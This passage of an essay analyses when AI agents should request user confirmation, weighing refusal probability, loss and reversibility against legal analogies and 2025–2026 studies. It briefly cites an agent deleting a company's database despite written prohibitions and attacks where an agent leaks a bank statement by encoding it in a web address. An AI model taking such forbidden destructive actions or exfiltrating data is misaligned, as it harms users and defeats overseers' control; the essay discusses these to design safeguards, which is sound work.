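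**Experienced users seem to need fewer confirmation requests.** German law similarly lets merchants guarantee debts by telephone in the course of business. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% after 750 sessions. Experienced users still paid attention, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users.

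But interrupting works only if the action takes long enough for the user to step in. A programmer can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a file, but not after a payment has gone through. The exemption should also cover only the kinds of action she has experience with, so years of writing software shouldn't exempt her from confirming a guarantee.

### Can an agent rate its own actions?

The rule's most serious weakness is that the agent may have to estimate p, L and r itself. An agent that has misunderstood the student will probably also underestimate the chance that she would refuse, so it will be less likely to ask her when she most needs it to.

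Even people find r hard to rate. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' tools into five classes, from those that change nothing to those whose effects nobody can undo. When Sufi reviewed 148 ratings in their registry, only 75 matched, and 67 of the others were stricter. Sufi had approved most of them in batches on an AI system's suggestion, so the review wasn't independent, and the true agreement could be higher or lower. Some ratings differed because the class depends on facts outside the tool, such as whether anyone has already seen a file.

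Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible relies on ratings by Claude. Most actions are plausibly harmless, but 0.8% of a million actions is still 8,000, and the estimate doesn't show whether an agent would recognise those 8,000 in advance.

A cautious default helps, such as Waghmare and Sufi's rule that any tool their system doesn't recognise goes in the most serious class. Developers can also set minimum levels by category, so an agent can ask for confirmation more often than the minimum requires but never less often. A guarantee would then always need confirmation, even if the agent was 99% sure that the student wanted it.

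The rule also belongs in separate software, not just in the agent's instructions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) notes that an agent deleted PocketOS's database despite written instructions prohibiting destructive operations.

### Harm from small steps and harm to other people

Adding up split actions deals with a series of small payments by one user, but not with small losses spread over many users. If the same agent orders ink once for each of a million people, the total expected loss is £200,000. Asking them all to confirm would prevent £140,000 of that but cost £500,000, so the agent is right to follow the rule and not ask. The developer should look for the fault instead, because one correction could help every user.

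Steps that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. Reading a bank statement changes nothing, and neither, usually, does opening a web page, but an agent can leak the statement by putting its contents in the page's address. Waghmare and Sufi tested different rules for when to ask for confirmation on recordings of agents, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. A simple rule based on whether an action reads or changes something would have required confirmation before 18 of these. A rule that became stricter once the agent had read any data would have required it before all 29.

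The stricter rule required only nine more confirmation requests across 1,209 harmless runs, 1,904 instead of 1,895. It covered additional attacks only because it treated web pages as a possible leak. The recordings also can't show whether a user would have said no.

L also counts only the user's losses. If the student's agent posts a friend's medical news, the student may lose nothing and would happily approve the post. Adding the friend's loss to L makes the agent more likely to ask the student, but the friend should decide, or the agent should refuse. The land register similarly protects later buyers and lenders, even when the buyer and seller would be content with a handshake.

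Undoing an action can hurt other people too. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent edits a file, a colleague then adds a paragraph, and the system restores the old version. This recovers the user's file but deletes the colleague's paragraph. Merging the versions instead kept the colleague's work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs. If they overlapped, the system had to leave the conflict unresolved.

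### When nobody feels the act

Someone who gives away €10,000 in cash counts out the notes and can still change her mind before handing them over. An agent can make the same gift when its user is asleep and can't reconsider.

Developers therefore can't simply copy the law's list of acts that need legal form. People can make a large cash gift, buy a piano or throw away a box of family photographs without any legal form, but an agent given a vague instruction should ask for confirmation before doing any of them. Physically doing these things makes a person think about them, and a confirmation step has to prompt some of that thought when an agent acts instead.

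This applies less if the user has already made the decision. If the student writes "give £100 to the hospice in Leeds today", she has named the act, the amount and the recipient, and has probably thought about it as much as she would at a donation box. She would almost certainly say yes if asked to confirm, so a second question would add little. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a question has no positive information value if the answer can't change what the agent believes, is allowed to do, or does next.

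The exceptions are acts where people often don't understand what they are asking for. "Tell the landlord I'll cover Sam's rent if he can't" also names the act, but the student may not realise that she could owe £1,800. Because her instruction didn't mention that sum, the agent should state it when asking her to confirm.

### Fixed lists, learned preferences and undo

A developer could avoid all these estimates by using a fixed list. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything above a limit the user has set. Its example of unusual behaviour is choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median distance.

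Fixed lists, like legal categories, make it clear in advance what they cover, but they also group trivial actions with serious ones. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments, which would cover both a £3 bus fare and a £3,000 deposit. The rule is more useful for deciding what belongs on the list and where to set limits than for making a new calculation before every action.

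Agents could instead learn what each user tends to approve. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) aims to use a handful of earlier situations to predict people's decisions about sharing data. Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, use the fact that permissions often form a hierarchy. If a user won't let an agent open her email, it makes no sense to predict that she will let it send email. They report that their predictions were strong and never violated the hierarchy.

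But predictions can reproduce people's bad habits. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) collected 14,682 decisions about smartphone permissions and 307 short statements of what people wanted. Language models agreed with the majority's decision in up to 86% of cases. Adding a person's statement improved agreement with that person, but following the statement strictly could be less safe because people tend to allow too much. *Options, Not Clicks* adds that a prediction can't guarantee that a critical limit will hold.

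Learned preferences are therefore a reasonable way to estimate p for common, recoverable actions, but a poor way to decide about a guarantee, because the agent may have no earlier guarantees to learn from.

Making actions reversible is the most attractive alternative to confirmation, since a higher r protects even people who never read a request. For example, an agent can save a copy of a file before changing it. If the saved copy works, the agent doesn't need to ask the student to confirm the edit. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems that plan a compensating action for each step, such as cancelling a booking, and run these actions in reverse order if the task fails.

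But undo works much better inside a computer than outside it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that developers can always roll back what an agent has in its context, but can only partly roll back the agent's changes to the world. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring something exactly: there must be a full record of the earlier state, the user must be able to restore it alone, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A sent email fails the last condition as soon as somebody reads it.

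Few systems offer even the easier kinds of undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found some way to roll back in only 27 of 435 works. Undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment, was rarer still. Developers should build undo wherever they can, because it saves users from answering questions. Undo can't help the student with her flatmate's guarantee, since the landlord has no reason to release her.
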